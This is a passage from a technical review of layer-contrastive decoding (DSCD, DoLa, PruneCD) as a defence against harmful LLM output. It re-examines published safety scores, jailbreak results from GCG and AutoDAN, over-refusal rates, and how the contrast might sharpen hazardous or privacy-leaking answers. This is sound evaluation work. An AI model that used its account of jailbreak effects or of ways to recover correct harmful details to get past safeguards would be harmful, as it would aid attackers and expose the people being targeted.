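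That experiment changed the model's weights rather than contrasting layers, so it doesn't prove that subtracting H weakens refusals. But DoLa had already made LLaMA-33B much less likely to answer "I have no comment". Counting refusals separately, with and without H, would show whether DSCD has the same side effect.

### Fluency, helpfulness and running time

DSCD lowered fluency on SafeEdit in all four models. The fluency score, which is based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive words), fell from 7.33 to 6.87 in Llama 2 Chat with Mode 1 and from 7.22 to 6.03 in Mistral. But in the separate comparison with SafeDecoding, Mode 2 raised Llama 2's fluency on SafeEdit from 7.22 to 7.40. The paper's claim that DSCD preserves fluency holds in that comparison but not in the main results.

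On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, Llama 2 Chat appears to have answered 93.9 per cent without a defence, 91.8 per cent with DSCD's Mode 2 and 77.6 per cent with SafeDecoding. These percentages fit a sample of 49 instructions, so the model answered one fewer with DSCD and eight fewer with SafeDecoding. The DSCD result is encouraging, but few ordinary instructions resemble harmful requests, so AlpacaEval is not a demanding test for over-refusal.

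DSCD also left general performance intact on the tests the researchers ran. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 43.1 to 48.0 per cent in Qwen2, from 6.0 to 11.0 per cent in Mistral, and by one point in the uncensored Llama 2. Some improvement in truthfulness is expected because H is DoLa's contrast layer.

The effect on running time is harder to pin down, as the published times in seconds show.

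| Model | No defence | Mode 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.87 | 80.47 | +5% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 74.52 | 86.51 | +16% |
| Uncensored Llama 2, one comparison | 65.98 | 56.54 | −14% |
| Uncensored Llama 2, another comparison | 65.86 | 69.54 | +6% |

The method appears to speed up the uncensored Llama 2 in one comparison and slow it down in another. The measurements probably cover whole replies, so a shorter reply would take less time even if each token took longer. Dong and colleagues give this explanation for their fine-tuned models, which tend to stop earlier. They put the average overhead for 7-billion-parameter models at about 2.2 per cent. Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem by timing DoLa per token.

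Mode 1 has no published running time. It needs two reference replies for each question and reads predictions from every layer, so it should take considerably more compute than Mode 2. To compare the modes fairly, operators would need per-token times and the compute used to produce the reference replies.

### Adding DSCD to other safety methods

DSCD changes only the decoding step, so it can run on a model that other methods have already made safer. The researchers combined it with three methods that change a model's weights. DINM finds the toxic layer and edits it to remove harmful behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer one reply over another. The table gives average SafeEdit scores without and with DSCD's Mode 1.

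| Model and existing method | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat with DINM | 95.20 → 98.81 | 61.33 → 63.67 |
| Mistral with DINM | 74.84 → 78.47 | – |
| Qwen2 with DINM | – | 74.28 → 79.37 |
| Qwen2 with SFT | 56.40 → 72.80 | 62.40 → 70.80 |
| Qwen2 with DPO | 50.79 → 53.99 | 48.80 → 55.60 |
| Uncensored Llama 2 with SFT | 71.80 → 75.00 | Unreliable |
| Uncensored Llama 2 with DPO | 56.40 → 61.20 | Unreliable |

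The combination did better in every usable comparison. The strongest evidence is for Qwen2 with SFT, where the gain was at least 8 points under both judges. Under GPT-4o, that gain is about twice its standard error, assuming each test had 50 prompts, as the percentages suggest.

In Llama 2 Chat, editing the weights with DINM alone raised the GPT-4o score by 18.5 points, while layer contrast with DSCD alone raised it by 2.9. Adding DSCD to DINM raised the score by a further 2.3 points, but fluency fell from 5.85 to 5.11. With SafeDecoding, Mode 2 raised the RoBERTa average from 59.6 to 62.0.

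The GPT-4o results for the uncensored Llama 2 are unreliable because of another apparent copying error. All four rows that combine DSCD with SFT or DPO are identical to those in the RoBERTa results. The two judges are very unlikely to have produced the same 20 percentages, since their scores differ widely elsewhere and the corresponding rows for Qwen2 aren't identical. The four rows therefore don't independently confirm the RoBERTa scores.

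### Later tests and newer models

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Llama 2 and not the newer Llama 3. DSCD has received little attention in later work. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They cite DSCD as an example of self-guided decoding but leave it out of their table of detoxification methods.

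The closest thing to an independent test used DoLa itself. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They tried candidate layers from the lower half of each model and from the upper half, as in Hugging Face's "low" and "high" options.

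They found that methods acting on a model's output modestly improved safety and truthfulness, usually with little effect on usefulness or resistance to attacks. This finding covers DoLa together with ROSE, which contrasts two prompts instead of two layers. Only ROSE was designed for safety, so it may account for most of the safety improvement.

Si and colleagues measured safety by searching replies for typical refusal phrases. This could hide an effect of layer contrast in either direction. The search might miss refusals if DoLa made the model word them unusually, and it would count a reply as safe if DoLa made the model begin with "I'm sorry" and then comply.

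Other recent comparisons don't test DSCD. *TERM* (2026) uses ROSE and Self-CD as its decoding baselines, both of which contrast predictions made under different prompts. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several safeguards on six chat models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. One of its results shows why testing on newer models matters. SafeInfer, which adjusts hidden states and token choices during decoding, failed to reduce harmful compliance under jailbreaks on Qwen2 or Qwen3. Average harmful compliance rose from 20.6 without a defence to 22.4 with SafeInfer on Qwen2, and from 17.6 to 18.4 on Qwen3.

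DSCD might also transfer poorly, because operators have to find its toxic layer separately for each model. In the original experiments, Qwen2's safety and hallucination layers were deep in the network, unlike those of the other models. An operator with a newer model would need paired safe and unsafe replies to locate T, but could then run Mode 2 without them. *Beyond Tokens*, the 2026 survey, presents layer contrast mainly through research on factuality, so DSCD is still unusual in using it for safety.

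## Do the gains hold across categories of misuse?

No published test of layer contrast appears to give separate results for harassment, malware, fraud and other misuse categories. The closest evidence comes from tests of DSCD and DoLa. On three more sets of harmful questions, some models became safer with DSCD and others less safe. In a 2026 comparison by Si and colleagues, DoLa changed refusal rates by a few percentage points at most. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

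### DSCD on three more datasets

Dong and colleagues also ran DSCD on HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and AdvBench, with the same four models and two judges as in their main experiments. The table gives the defence success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, without and with DSCD.

| Model | HarmfulQA (%) | DangerousQA (%) | AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 89.11 → 93.07 | 86.14 → 82.18 | 34.83 → 43.78 |
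| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 96.04 → 97.03 | 67.33 → 73.27 | 73.27 → 75.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.10 → 91.09 | 65.35 → 69.31 | 71.29 → 70.30 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.04 → 98.02 | 39.60 → 34.65 | 95.05 → 95.05 |
| Published average change | +1.98 | +0.99 | +2.49 |

The published average for DangerousQA is wrong. The four changes are −3.96, +5.94, +3.96 and −4.95 points, which add up to 0.99, so their average is about 0.25. The averages for the other two datasets are correct. Correcting the error lowers the overall gain under GPT-4o from 1.82 points to 1.57.

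Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the gain on DangerousQA is modest, but they conclude that DSCD "consistently demonstrates generalizable detoxification effects on harmful datasets". They base this claim on the three average changes, which are all positive. But two of the four models became less safe on DangerousQA, so an operator who runs only one model may not see the average gain.

The two judges also disagree about which models those were. The next table shows the change in each model's DangerousQA score, in percentage points.

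| Model | GPT-4o | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | −4.0 | +21.8 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | +5.9 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.0 | −16.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −5.0 | +4.0 |

For every model, performance improved under one judge and declined under the other. Mistral's score from RoBERTa fell from 62.38 to 45.54, while its score from GPT-4o rose.

The DangerousQA scores without DSCD are also strange. GPT-4o rated 86 per cent of the uncensored model's replies safe, but only 40 per cent of the safety-trained chat model's. RoBERTa ranked the two models the other way round, at 41 and 94 per cent. On AdvBench, GPT-4o gave the chat model a far higher score than the uncensored one, so the two DangerousQA rows may have been swapped. A swap would not change the average, because both models became less safe with DSCD according to GPT-4o.

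RoBERTa's other scores vary just as much. On HarmfulQA, Mistral's score rose from 72.59 to 85.93, while Qwen2's fell from 66.67 to 59.26. On AdvBench, Mistral's score fell from 64.68 to 51.24. DSCD made Mistral safer on one set of harmful questions and less safe on two others, by RoBERTa's scores.

### How much of this could be chance?

The GPT-4o percentages for DangerousQA all fit a sample of 101 prompts. For example, 39.60 per cent is 40 out of 101. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is

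√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for Llama 2 Chat is √(0.396 × 0.604/101), or about 4.9 percentage points. Comparing two such rates adds the uncertainty of the second. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, so the model's fall of 5 points is well within the range of chance.

In numbers of replies, the four changes are −4, +6, +4 and −5, so DSCD produced one more safe reply out of 404. The standard error of the average change is about 3 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 6.

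A paired analysis could be more precise if both conditions used the same 101 prompts. Llama 2 Chat's net loss of five safe replies could mean that five became unsafe and none became safe, giving a standard error of 2.2 points, or that 15 became unsafe and 10 became safe, giving a standard error of 4.9 points. Dong and colleagues published only the totals, which fit either case.

Some of the RoBERTa changes are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Mistral's fall is about 2.4 standard errors on DangerousQA and 2.8 on AdvBench, and the uncensored model's gain on DangerousQA is about 3.2. But Dong and colleagues distrust RoBERTa as a judge. These results suggest that DSCD changed the models' wording more on some prompts than on others, which may or may not have changed how harmful the replies were.

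The most consistent result is for HarmfulQA under GPT-4o, where all four models improved. They had little room to improve, since 89 to 96 per cent of their replies were already safe. The gain was eight more safe replies out of 404.

### New attack prompts and new questions

SafeEdit, the dataset behind DSCD's main results, offers another way to check whether the gains carry over. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced it with 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories and 48 attack prompts, which are jailbreak texts placed around a question. Its scores show what happens when the attack prompt, the question or both are replaced, and when the question is given alone.

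The benchmark was built for methods that edit a model's weights using one harmful example and must then work on others. DSCD doesn't learn from an example, so "new" prompts are a less demanding test for it. In Mode 2, which uses the same toxic layer for every prompt, the original questions are just as new as the replacements. The separate scores still show whether the gains depend more on the attack or on the question.

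This table gives the change in defence success rate with Mode 1, in percentage points.

| Model and judge | New attack prompt | New question | Both new | No attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, RoBERTa | +22.9 | +0.7 | +13.3 | −2.3 |
| Mistral, RoBERTa | +13.7 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +8.9 |
| Qwen2, RoBERTa | +21.5 | +20.7 | +23.7 | −6.7 |
| Uncensored Llama 2, RoBERTa | +12.0 | +2.3 | +13.1 | +17.6 |
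| Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4o | +9.4 | −8.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2, GPT-4o | +14.3 | −2.0 | +12.2 | −4.1 |

Under RoBERTa, the average gain was 17.5 points with new attack prompts but only 7.2 points with new questions. Under GPT-4o, both models improved with new attack prompts and did worse with new questions. One explanation is that Mode 1 weakens the effect of jailbreak wording more than it changes how the model responds to the request's subject. If so, a good score against many jailbreaks would be weak evidence of protection across misuse categories.

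Mode 2 doesn't show the same pattern. Its average gain under RoBERTa was 9.5 points for both new attack prompts and new questions. Under GPT-4o, its score on new questions fell by 12.3 points for Llama 2 Chat and rose by 8.2 for Qwen2. The GPT-4o samples are so small that each of these changes has a standard error of about 10 points.

The last column covers plain harmful questions, which matter because many real requests contain no jailbreak. For Llama 2 Chat and Qwen2, both judges rated replies to these questions slightly less safe under Mode 1. None of these drops is much larger than its standard error, but the odds condition would predict a drop if both layers already favoured a refusal, since the contrast then removes some of the refusal's lead.

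### Why a dataset is not a category

SafeEdit's new questions come from the same nine categories as its original ones, so they test new wording and details within familiar kinds of harm. Dong and colleagues combined all nine categories in every score they published.

Dong's team could have separated DSCD's results by category. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* used the category labels to break down the results of DINM, the weight-editing method that DSCD borrows from, and also examined which layers trigger toxic output across categories. If Dong's team kept the replies from DSCD's largest test, which appears to have used 1,350 prompts, the team could sort the replies by category without running the models again. An even split would give 150 prompts per category and a standard error of about 4 percentage points for each rate.

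The other datasets each cover several categories too, despite their names. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), AdvBench covers profanity, graphic depictions, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime, and dangerous or illegal activities. The questions in DangerousQA are built around six adjectives: racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic and harmful. When Llama 2 Chat gave five fewer safe replies on DangerousQA, those replies could have been to questions about sexist stereotypes, illegal acts or a mixture.

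A gain on a mixed dataset can hide a serious loss in one category. Suppose a dataset has 80 requests for insults and 20 for fraudulent emails. A safeguard raises the number of safe replies from 40 to 56 for insults and lowers it from 10 to 4 for fraud. The overall share of safe replies rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the share for fraud falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

Definitions of harm can also differ between datasets. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no training and found that the datasets varied widely. They note that one dataset may focus on harmful content while another includes copyright violations, so safety scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

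### DoLa's effects on safety, truthfulness and bias

Si and colleagues measured DoLa's effect on safety by the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench prompts, on truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and on bias with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model answers with a stereotype. Each cell in the table gives the score without DoLa, then with candidate layers from the lower half of the model, then with layers from the upper half. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

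| Model | HarmBench refusals (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | BBQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5, 70.5, 70.0 | 48.7, 48.7, 48.7 | 86.7, 86.7, 86.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5, 99.0, 98.5 | 31.5, 31.2, 31.3 | 46.1, 46.0, 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5, 90.5, 91.0 | 30.7, 30.7, 31.0 | 83.7, 84.2, 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0, 87.0, 92.5 | 41.1, 41.1, 38.2 | 94.8, 95.0, 94.2 |

Si and colleagues describe the safety gains with upper layers as modest but consistent in most cases. Across the four models, upper layers increased refusals by 15 out of 800, and lower layers by five. The largest gain was nine refusals (4.5 percentage points) in the 70B model, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

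Alongside that gain, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 2.9 points and BBQ accuracy by 0.6 in the same model with the same layers. These drops could also be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that a setting chosen for safety will improve truthfulness or reduce bias.

The large TruthfulQA gains reported in 2023 did not reappear in tests by Si and colleagues, who suspect this is because the original tests put worked examples in the prompt and theirs did not. Another possibility is that the contrast barely affected the scoring of multiple-choice answers. Mistral's scores on TruthfulQA, BBQ and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were identical to three decimal places with and without DoLa.

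The extra refusals on HarmBench don't seem to be part of a general rise in refusals. On the harmless requests in XSTest, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 9 to 5 per cent with either set of layers, and Llama 2's from 40 to 34 per cent with lower layers. This would be an advantage if larger samples confirmed it, because many safeguards reduce harm partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

DoLa's effect on jailbreaks depended on the attack. GCG adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful prompt, while AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts that read like ordinary text. The researchers ran both on the three smaller models. With DoLa, GCG's success rate fell by 1 to 6 percentage points in all six comparisons. AutoDAN's success rate fell on Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B, but on Llama 2 it rose from 1.0 per cent to 4.5 per cent with lower layers and 2.5 per cent with upper layers.

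The study reports one HarmBench score per model, so it can't show which kinds of request DoLa affected. Its scoring method would also make a breakdown by category hard to trust. The phrases it treats as signs of refusal include "illegal", "harmful" and "As an". A reply that explains a scam and then mentions that it is illegal could count as a refusal, while a reply full of insults would be less likely to contain any of them.

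### Do safeguards and models treat categories differently?

Tests of other safeguards show that an average can hide large differences between categories of misuse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared systems that classify users' prompts as harmful or harmless. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 11 misuse categories with 30 plainly harmful prompts in each. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each of four systems flagged in five of the categories. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

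| System | CBRN | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Privacy | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Lakera | 63.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

GPT-4 detected about 87 per cent of the plainly harmful prompts, but its rate ranged from 30 per cent for expert advice to 100 per cent for weapons, privacy and physical harm. The other BELLS categories are harassment and discrimination, economic harm, fraud and deception, sexual or adult content, and government decision-making. With 30 prompts per category, each rate has a standard error of up to 9 points, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, which may have raised its scores.

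These systems classify prompts and don't change how a model generates text, so their figures don't show how well layer contrast would work. They do suggest that some kinds of harm, such as dangerous medical or legal advice, are harder for language models to recognise. If so, layer contrast would have a smaller shift towards refusal to amplify in those cases.

A model may answer a prompt even when it recognises it as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to respond to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 per cent of the prompts it had identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Layer contrast may have the most room to help on such prompts.

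Research on hidden states also suggests that the best contrast layer could vary by category. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined four layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that people can often interpret. It measured how strongly HarmBench requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation activated features linked to harm.

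Layer 3 responded weakly and similarly to all four categories. Layer 7 responded strongly to drugs and phishing. Layer 11 responded most to phishing and also more strongly to disinformation. Layer 15 responded strongly to malware, drugs and phishing. The researchers concluded that no single layer captures all the information relevant to safety.

A contrast layer that works for phishing might therefore be a poor choice for malware, although the strength of a feature doesn't determine which token the model is most likely to output. The four layers are also all in the first half of the model, so they provide no evidence about the late layers that DSCD treats as toxic.

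### What the odds condition predicts for five kinds of misuse

Applying the odds condition to any category means asking whether there is a safe alternative at the position where the harm occurs, and whether the model moves towards it in the later layers. No test has measured the odds of harm separately for each category, so the answers below are predictions.

**Profanity** is the most favourable case because the harm often lies in a single word, which a milder one can usually replace. If safety training lowers the probability of swear words in the later layers, subtracting an earlier layer should lower it further.

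DSCD may control offensive vocabulary more reliably than it controls whether the model helps with a harmful request. In Dong and colleagues' swear-word test, DSCD roughly halved the word's average probability, while the reversed formula raised it by 11.2 per cent. On SafeEdit, reversing the formula made little difference. Even for vocabulary, the effect depends on the model, since Mistral's five most likely next tokens were the same with and without DSCD.

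Whether a model provides hazardous know-how, such as instructions for making malware or a weapon, depends mainly on how its reply begins. If contrasting the layers leads the model to begin with a refusal, the user gets no instructions.

If it fails, the contrast still applies to the rest of the answer, where it might replace a wrong technical detail with a correct one. Suppose the instructions require a particular setting. The contrast layer gives the wrong setting a probability of 0.50 and the right one 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding would write the wrong setting, and the instructions would fail. The contrast divides the final layer's probabilities by the contrast layer's, which gives 0.9 for the wrong setting and 4 for the right one, so the model writes the right one.

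The calculation is the same as the one that replaced "Seattle" with "Olympia", so a method designed to improve factual accuracy could make some hazardous answers more useful to an attacker. No published test of layer contrast seems to have checked this. A judge that only labels replies safe or unsafe would miss the change, because the answer would be unsafe with or without the method.

Recent results suggest that any such effect would be small. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a net gain of only two to four answers out of 400 for the best settings that kept at least 97 per cent of a model's correct answers. It argues that intermediate layers hold too little information about rare facts, so subtracting them mainly adds noise. In one Qwen model, strong subtraction of layer 35 preserved only 1 per cent of the correct answers. Hazardous instructions often depend on rare facts, so the contrast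 might garble those instructions instead of correcting them.

**Disinformation** may or may not become harder to produce. A user who asks for a false news story wants false statements, and a contrast that favours true ones could spoil the story. But the user will often put the false claim in the prompt. Chuang and colleagues found that predictions for words copied from the question changed very little after the middle layers, so the contrast would probably leave the claim in place.

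Layer-contrastive decoding could make disinformation more believable. Convincing disinformation often surrounds one false claim with accurate names, dates and places, and the method might correct these details but leave the false claim in place. A test should therefore measure whether the model refuses, whether the false claim remains and how many of the supporting details are accurate.

**Privacy** violations can also involve true statements. A user might ask for a private person's telephone number, which the model may have memorised in training. Suppose the contrast layer gives a common area code a probability of 0.40 and the person's real area code 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.35 and 0.30. Greedy decoding would choose the common code, which is wrong. Contrastive decoding divides each final-layer probability by the contrast-layer one, which gives 0.875 for the common code and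 6 for the real code. It therefore chooses the real code and reveals part of the person's number.

The odds condition fails here because the harmful token is the correct one and gains probability in the late layers. This is plausible because Chuang and colleagues found that predictions for names often kept changing into the upper layers. Layer contrast could still help if the model refuses at the start. But once the model has started to answer, the mechanism that recovers a prizewinner's name could also recover a private address.

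**Copyright** is difficult for another reason. A model that has memorised a song or a page of a novel may give each next word a probability near 100 per cent. Above about 91 per cent, the cut-off removes every other token, so neither the contrast nor the standard repetition penalty can change the choice.

The cut-off can make copying more likely than under unrestricted sampling. If the model gives each of the next 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.95, sampling from the full distribution reproduces all 50 about 8 per cent of the time. With the cut-off, the correct token is the only candidate at every step, so the model always reproduces the passage. Nucleus sampling with a limit of 90 per cent would have the same effect. Greedy decoding would copy the passage with or without the contrast.

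Where the model is less certain, the contrast would make copying more likely if the memorised word gained probability in the later layers, and less likely if a more ordinary word did. Testing this requires checking long replies for passages that match the original text, because no single token shows that the model is copying.

### What a sound category-level test would require

BELLS is a reasonable starting point for the categories, but a test of layer contrast would need to add copyright, which is not among its 11 categories. Its privacy category includes requests for a method, such as how to track someone's location in secret. Requests for a specific fact, such as someone's home address, should be scored separately because the contrast could affect them differently. Each prompt should also appear with and without a jailbreak, so that better resistance to an attack isn't mistaken for better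 handling of the subject.

Every prompt should then go through the same model with ordinary decoding and with layer contrast. The main result would be how many replies in each category changed from unsafe to safe and how many changed from safe to unsafe. Running one prompt at a time would prevent other prompts in a batch from influencing the choice of contrast layer. If the replies are sampled, each prompt would need several runs.

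Detecting a gain within one category would take a much larger sample than the DSCD experiments used. Suppose layer contrast changes 10 per cent of the replies in a category from unsafe to safe and 5 per cent from safe to unsafe, a net gain of 5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need about 470 prompts in the category if both conditions used the same prompts, or about 1,470 per condition if they used separate sets. With the 30 prompts per category in BELLS, the standard error of the paired gain would be about 7 points, which is larger than the gain itself.

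Testing many categories also increases the risk of false alarms. If the safeguard had no effect, 11 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The researchers should therefore correct for the number of categories and publish all the results, including those for categories that got worse.

Two judges should assess each reply without knowing which decoder produced it. One could be a language model with written instructions for each category, and the other a trained person who assesses at least a random sample. They should label each reply as a refusal, safe help, harmful help or unreadable text. If they disagree about whether a category improved, as GPT-4o and RoBERTa did for every model on DangerousQA, the result should count as unresolved.

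Each category also needs harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones. A privacy test could ask how to obtain one's own credit record, and a malware test could ask how to remove a virus. BELLS includes 330 benign and 330 borderline prompts, but the benign ones are mostly ordinary questions, such as whether the model likes going to the cinema. Testing with these benign prompts might not reveal a rise in refusals that affects only one category.

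Researchers can test the accuracy of a model's hazardous know-how without publishing dangerous instructions. They could ask harmless technical questions that require similar skills, such as the steps for a safe laboratory procedure, and check whether layer contrast makes the answers more complete and correct. If accuracy rises but the model doesn't refuse harmful requests more often, that would support the concern that layer contrast can help attackers.

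The choice of layers needs to be checked for overfitting. The researchers could choose the contrast layer and strength using ten categories, test them on the eleventh, and repeat until every category has been left out once. They could then choose the settings again for each category, using separate prompts from that category. If these new settings work much better, a single setting is unlikely to protect against unanticipated kinds of misuse.

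Recording the predictions at each layer would help explain the results. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) took a similar approach with models that answer questions about images, measuring the log-odds of a "Yes" answer at each layer and how far the contrast moved them. It also identified false "Yes" answers that the contrast pushed further towards "Yes". A safety test could likewise measure the odds of complying against refusing, and count the harmful requests on which the contrast made compliance more likely.

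The same work also checked whether the size of the contrast on each question mattered. A safety version of this check would replace the layer comparison with the same bonus on every prompt for the opening words of a refusal. If this prevented as many harmful replies in each category without causing more over-refusal, there would be little reason to subtract a layer.

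## What else makes the contrast fail?

Layer contrast can also fail for reasons that don't depend on the kind of harm. The contrast layer may hold no usable prediction, or it may favour words in the wrong language. Subtracting it can damage more answers than it repairs. A test score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the layers. Nearly all the evidence comes from factual questions, maths problems and image descriptions, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

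### Flat early exits

*PruneCD* measured how much information DoLa's early exits contain, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 1,000 trivia questions. One measure was entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The final layer's predictions had an average entropy of 1.37. The early exits averaged 11.75, almost the same as a perfectly even distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens, which has an entropy of log(128,256), or about 11.76. On average, the early exit's 25 most likely tokens included only 0.43 of the final layer's top 25.

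DoLa's rule for picking the contrast layer makes the problem worse. It picks the layer with the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer, and the divergence between an almost even distribution and a sharply peaked one is close to the maximum. The rule therefore tends to pick a flat layer over a more informative one. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, DoLa consistently selected the lowest candidate layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31 and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. The rule was meant to adapt to each token, but in this model it amounted to using a fixed layer.

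Some of the flatness may come from the software. The PruneCD experiments generated text with Hugging Face's version of DoLa, which skips the final normalisation when it computes logits from an intermediate layer. If that layer's hidden state is a short vector, the logits will all be close to zero, and softmax will turn them into nearly equal probabilities. In PruneCD's worked example, the top early-exit logits were below 0.3, which fits this explanation.

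Normalisation alone may not solve the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* applied it to Mistral 7B and found that the top two logits still differed by at most about 0.3, or odds of only about 1.35 to 1, through the first 85 per cent of the layers.

A flat contrast layer doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it can still change the text through the repetition penalty. The standard penalty divides a positive score by 1.2 and multiplies a negative one by 1.2. Suppose a word already in the text has a probability of 0.50 and a new word has 0.20, which gives log-probabilities of −0.69 and −1.61. The penalty lowers the first to −0.83, so the repeated word still scores higher.

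Subtracting a flat layer adds 11.76 to both scores, raising them to 11.07 and 10.15. The penalty now lowers the first to 9.22, so the new word scores higher. Ordinary decoding applies the penalty to raw logits, which are on yet another scale. A difference between DoLa and ordinary decoding may therefore come from the penalty, even if both use the same penalty setting.

### Removing layers instead of exiting early

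PruneCD gets its second prediction from a copy of the model that skips a few middle layers and then completes the computation. It chooses the layers in advance:

1. It finds the half of the layers that the model can best do without when predicting ordinary web text.
2. It removes each of these layers on its own and measures the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.
3. It selects the layers whose removal lowered accuracy most, usually between three and eight in a 32-layer model.

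The purpose is to find layers that matter for facts but not for fluent language. In one example with Llama 3.1 8B, they were layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. Testing every possible set of four layers would have taken 35,960 trials.

On average, the pruned predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's predictions. PruneCD scores each token by log q_full − λ log q_pruned, where λ sets the strength of the contrast, and keeps the usual plausibility cut-off. The researchers used a λ between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA and between 0.1 and 0.3 for other question sets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as percentages.

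| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The gain on GSM8K is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the two runs are independent. The gain on TriviaQA is smaller than its standard error, even with more than 11,000 questions.

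Part of PruneCD's large gain on TruthfulQA comes from how the benchmark scores cautious answers. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. With PruneCD, the model often gave this reply and then explained why it was uncertain. The judges scored these answers as both truthful and informative, while "I have no comment" alone counts only as truthful. The explanation is more useful than a bare refusal, but it doesn't mean the model recalled more facts.

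PruneCD generated 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for greedy decoding and 30.8 for DoLa. It runs the full and pruned versions of the model as a batch of two, which keeps the delay small but uses more memory.

None of these tests measured safety. A safety version could select the layers whose removal makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The pruned copy would be more likely to comply than the full model, as the odds condition requires. Suitable layers might be hard to identify, because Li and Harris found that skipping a single later layer rarely turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

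### Languages other than English

Early exits can also make predictions in the wrong language. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) read predictions from each layer of Mistral 7B while it solved maths problems in Chinese. The early exits favoured English tokens and produced hardly any Chinese ones until the last few layers. This fits earlier research suggesting that such models first process the context, then form the concept for the next word, and finally convert it into the target language.

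A hypothetical harmful request in Chinese shows how this affects a safeguard. The contrast layer gives the English words "Sure" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, but gives their Chinese equivalents only 0.0002 and 0.0001. The final layer gives the Chinese words 0.45 and 0.40, and the English words fall below the plausibility cut-off.

Dividing the final layer's probabilities by the contrast layer's gives 2,250 for the Chinese word for "sure" and 4,000 for the Chinese word for "sorry", so the model refuses. If the contrast layer's two tiny probabilities for these words were swapped, the ratios would be 4,500 and 2,000, and the model would comply. The contrast layer clearly favors complying, but it does so through the probabilities of English words, which affect neither ratio.

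Zhu and colleagues proposed skipping a block of lower layers and keeping the upper ones, which convert concepts into words. The block covers an eighth of the model, or four layers out of 32. In one version, its position is random within the lower half, excluding the very lowest layers. In another, the block ends where the entropy of the early exits drops sharply.

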